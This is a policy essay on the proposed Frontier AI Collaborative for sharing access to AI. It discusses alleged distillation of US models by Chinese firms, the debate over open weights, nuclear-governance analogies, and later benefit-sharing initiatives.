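In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024. They also said the companies had evaded regional restrictions through proxy services known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.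 Caixin Global (2026) reported that Anthropic had earlier accused three of the companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

The agencies also alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to the background note to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The release came less than five weeks after the US government issued an order meant to keep Fable from foreigners. If the allegation is true, the order came too late or left Moonshot another way to get the data.

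Some details in the advisory are puzzling. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until that September. They also describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. That is much harder to establish than the existence of the accounts, because a company can distil a great deal and still depend on its own engineers and chips.

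China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It said distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports the ministry's charge that Washington wants to monopolize computing power and data and prevent other countries from sharing in AI's achievements. As reported, the ministry did not address the proxies or shared subscriptions. But its complaint about monopoly would appeal to many of the countries a Collaborative is supposed to serve. American industry is also divided. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a joint letter opposing the aggressive stance, according to Caixin Global.

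Distillation also makes it less effective to exclude states with military aims. Researchers linked to the Chinese military use the technique widely, according to a Reuters review carried by MyJoyOnline. A government that cannot join the Collaborative might still distill its models through a member's account, and a larger membership would make such accounts harder to spot.

Countermeasures against distillation could hurt legitimate users. NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. A national programme that bought access in bulk for schools or hospitals might show the same patterns. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would be dangerous if the user were actually an engineer checking a power grid. A Collaborative would need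 a contract that prohibited altered answers for approved members, and then a better way to verify who those members were.

### The dispute over open weights

A state that the Collaborative turned away could also download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. In late 2026 the strongest of these are Chinese and some months behind the best American models. Chinese models, open or not, had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to the law and policy site Just Security. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put the gap at just a few months in July.

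A short gap makes access to the Collaborative a weaker reward for joining a governance regime, but it also makes some sharing less risky. If a similar model is already public, sharing another adds little danger, and the Collaborative could spend its effort adapting it to local needs.

The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, point out that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and that well-meaning users can weaken them by accident when they fine-tune it. They acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but thought waiting for proof could be harmful. They propose tiered release, in which a developer opens a model only with credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated.

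Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can undermine safety. People who can't get a model through a supervised channel may use an unauthorised one, turn to a provider under weaker rules or become more dependent on foreign cloud companies. Countries that can't train their own models would lose one of their few ways to build AI capacity. Gomes therefore wants restrictions to come with supervised alternatives, and favours safeguards built into chips. These safeguards would take years to spread because existing chips would stay in use.

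Gomes has good evidence that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But neither figure shows that restrictions make the world more dangerous overall, since they may also stop or delay many people who don't try to evade them. Gomes also observes that fine-tuning can defeat the safeguards of closed models as well as open ones. That is true where the provider allows fine-tuning, but the provider can withdraw access, which is impossible once the weights are public.

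Whether refusing someone a model prevents harm depends largely on whether they can get an equally good one elsewhere. For abilities that open models already have, Gomes has the better case, and a refusal mostly hurts people who would have followed the rules. If a model has a new ability to find software flaws, delaying its release by even a few months could give grid operators time to make repairs. A Collaborative could give defenders supervised access during those months and release the weights once open models had caught up. It would have to give defenders access early, including those in countries with no AI company, or the delay would protect only the places that already had access.

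## How was the proposal received, and what has come of it?

Hardly anyone seems to have criticised the Collaborative by name. Later writers tend to list it with the white paper's other three institutions without discussing it further. The fullest direct response came in the same year as the proposal, in *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI review in which Maas and Villalobos classed the fuel bank as a conditional distributor.

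One review sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven groups. Plans to inspect or restrict AI were especially common, but only a handful of proposals would distribute access to it. One came from the Elders, a group of former world leaders who wanted an agency like the IAEA to share AI's benefits with poorer countries. Another came from Stafford and Trager, the second of whom also worked on the white paper. They argued that when one country is so far ahead that its rivals cannot hope to catch up, both sides gain from a deal in which the rivals get the technology and the leader keeps its lead. They called this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". A country with no AI industry fits that description, but China does not, because its best models are only months behind. The argument therefore supports a bargain with underserved societies better than one meant to calm a race between great powers.

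Maas and Villalobos repeated the white paper's own doubts about the Collaborative and predicted a criticism that the paper had not discussed. Michael Veale and colleagues had described a "paradox of participation" in projects that promise AI for good, where organisers invite people from the Global South but offer neither the resources nor the reforms that would give them real influence. Maas and Villalobos expected critics to say the same of bodies that distribute access to AI, particularly those that attach conditions.

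The Collaborative would be vulnerable to this criticism because its designers worked in Britain, Canada and the United States and did not say how recipient countries would vote. Many countries are also absent from existing AI governance initiatives. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites a UN count of seven major initiatives outside the United Nations. The G7 countries belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none.

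Later papers mostly mention the fuel bank in passing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for example, summarises the four institutions and names Gavi and the bank in a parenthesis as analogies for the one that provides access.

### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Critics have paid far more attention to nuclear analogies in general than to the fuel bank analogy, and they usually have an inspectorate in mind. By the time Google DeepMind announced the white paper, Ho had already warned that AI will be unlike nuclear technology. Pointing out differences therefore does not refute the proposal unless those differences would stop such an institution from working.

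AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the best case against the analogy, based on three differences between the technologies. One is that AI has uses in almost every industry, whereas nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use is as a weapon, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI's range of uses makes it hard to copy a rule like the fuel bank's, which ties each delivery to one named power plant.

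Another difference is that suppliers can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent input. Chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Yet smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. AI Frontiers describes the non-proliferation regime as in effect an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere.

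That is a serious problem for the Collaborative's second objective, which would use access as a reward for accepting rules. Since then, Chinese open-weight models have stayed close to the leading American ones, which is consistent with the argument, but the restrictions on Mythos Preview and Fable 5 show that companies and governments can still exclude people from the newest models, at least for a while. A Collaborative could offer access to the newest models as a reward, but it would have to keep adding newer ones.

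The remaining difference is that even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a state's strategic position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. If anything, this helps the first objective, because a clinic can benefit from a year-old model. But it also makes screening harder, because low-enriched uranium is below a physical threshold for weapons use, and no comparable threshold separates safe models from dangerous ones.

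AI Frontiers favors working through standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization instead. This is a reasonable approach to regulating AI, but it does not address who would supply AI to people who cannot afford it or whose languages it handles badly.

Some critics have practical objections to using the IAEA as a model. Maas and Villalobos report the argument that it developed too slowly, since it began work in 1957 but did not get its strongest inspection powers until 1997. They also cite Ian Stewart, who thinks its safeguards are a poor model for AI and prefers its advisory missions, in which outside experts assess how well prepared a country is for a nuclear programme. Similar visits might help a Collaborative judge which countries it could trust with a powerful AI model.

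Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use the comparison, including the white paper, and defends it. Hatz argues that a nuclear precedent can be useful without being a template. It can provide concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction to describe rivals deterring each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. It can also show what to avoid. The Soviet Union saw the 1946 plan for international control as a way to preserve American dominance, so an AI plan that locks in one country's lead will probably look unfair to its rivals. And it can make bold ideas respectable, because governments once seriously discussed giving up control of the most powerful technology they had.

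Hatz's defence of the analogy is modest, since Hatz does not claim that nuclear institutions would work for AI and considers it useful to discover that one would not. Hatz and AI Frontiers disagree mainly about how the analogy affects policy. AI Frontiers fears that it raises false hopes and diverts effort from practical measures, while Hatz values it partly because it encourages people to consider ambitious ones. Neither has evidence of how often these effects occur. Neither mentions the fuel bank, which is also absent from Ho's announcement, so the dispute bears on the bank only indirectly.

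### Later plans for sharing access

Others have since developed the idea of access in more detail, but it is hard to show that they took it from the Collaborative. Dennis and colleagues, for instance, cite the white paper when discussing the need for states to cooperate over risks, not for its proposal of an access body.

They define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits, and describe three ways to do it. Countries could share resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and training for engineers. They could share access to finished systems through subsidies, lower prices or open models. Or they could share the money AI makes, for example through a fund that owned stakes in AI companies and paid out the dividends internationally.

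Each option has its own difficulty. Computing power is of little use to a country without engineers. If a company charged less in poor countries, customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the discount. Money is the most flexible, since a government can spend it on whatever it needs most, such as power lines, but companies have little incentive to give it away. The white paper's Collaborative mostly belongs to the second category, with some of the first. The paper does not discuss sharing profits.

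Dennis and colleagues also discuss five general challenges to benefit sharing: it may be redundant, politically unworkable or dangerous, leading states may refuse to part with strategic technology, and powerful countries may use it for coercion. Ho and colleagues hoped that a neutral coalition with powerful AI would reduce the pressure to race. But in discussing the dangers, Dennis and colleagues say some models suggest that sharing technology can narrow the gap between leader and laggard and tempt the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, two of whom helped write the white paper, had modelled such races a year before it. The effect of a Collaborative would therefore depend on who received the technology and how close they already were to the frontier.

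A country that builds its public services on a donated model also becomes vulnerable to coercion, through threats to withdraw it. A leading state could restrict trade that would have happened anyway, then present lifting the restrictions as a benefit.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes safety in its definition of benefit sharing. Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The white paper had presented proliferation as a danger that access creates, whereas under this framework a scheme that spread dangerous capabilities would fail as benefit sharing. This definition is tidier, but access and safety still conflict whenever a country wants a capability that others consider too dangerous to share. According to Maas and Villalobos, Adan was already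 sketching a benefit-sharing model in 2023, so the framework's resemblance to the Collaborative need not reflect any influence.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a single International AI Agency that would set safeguards and monitor compliance, but also promote research, access and benefit sharing. Belfield takes this dual mandate from the IAEA's statute, and cites the white paper among earlier discussions of an IAEA for AI. Under a separate agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. The main reward for joining would therefore be access to advanced chips, whereas the Collaborative would have offered finished technology.

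Belfield's answer to the complaint that AI is intangible software applies best to hardware. Belfield accepts that the complaint may be true of a trained model but says it is not true of training, which might need five gigawatts for a single run by 2030, about as much as a city of a million people uses. This is a good argument for monitoring developers but a weaker one for providing access, because recipients usually want the trained model. Belfield also acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training made huge data centres unnecessary.

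The idea of conditional access still appears in newer work. Gomes suggests that countries could lose access to shared pools of computing power if they seriously broke the rules of a future regime. As with the nuclear regime, states would have to act together, since an agency cannot impose export controls by itself.

### Do markets make it redundant?

Companies may already be doing much of the Collaborative's work. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish the passive spread of resources through markets from deliberate benefit sharing. The passive spread has been very fast. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October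 2026). A Collaborative that only handed out chatbot accounts would add little.

But Bengio and colleagues found that AI use varies enormously between countries. Part of the reason is that many people are offline. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet in 2023, and cite a study of the region that found 47 percent of city dwellers online but only 12 percent of rural residents. They also note that most leading models worked best for English speakers.

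Price matters more to developers than to casual users. In early 2025, a million tokens of input and a million of output from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, cost about $18. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was about 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability were falling quickly, so price may remain a barrier mainly for the newest models.

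Computing power is much more concentrated than the use of AI. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. It concludes that states unable to build frontier models or obtain the hardware to train them will have to choose between dependency and weakness. An American app with a billion users does not spare them that choice, and may make them more dependent.

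So the redundancy argument works for basic access, at least for people who are online and speak a well-served language. It is weaker for local adaptation, and weaker still for reliability. The customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a decision in Washington had bought their access on the open market.

### Does anyone do the Collaborative's work?

Dennis and colleagues judged that, as of early 2025, no existing initiative was large or inclusive enough to count as a comprehensive global scheme. The US government had promised $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners had committed £80 million to AI for development in Africa. The US Export-Import Bank had authorised nearly $8 million over almost four years to help foreign buyers pay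 for American AI. For comparison, Dennis and colleagues expected a single training run to need as much as $1 billion of computing power by 2027.

Larger plans followed, but none began as a Frontier AI Collaborative. Belfield reports that before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, its head, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI. The summit launched Current AI, a partnership with an initial $400 million, which was set up to support open data and tools, not to buy frontier models for countries that lack them.

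In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. The same month, President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to models and applications. The programme could bring frontier models to more countries, but they would be sold commercially, with government help on financing, and the supplier's government could still stop the service. The United Nations' Global Digital Compact of 2024 asked the Secretary-General for ways to fund AI capacity-building through voluntary contributions. Capacity-building is more about helping countries use and develop AI than guaranteeing them a supply of any model.

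The principle of sharing AI has become easy to endorse. In December 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* proposed benefit-sharing mechanisms for India's upcoming AI summit. At the summit in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that AI must be shared equitably and not concentrated in a few hands, according to The National (2026).
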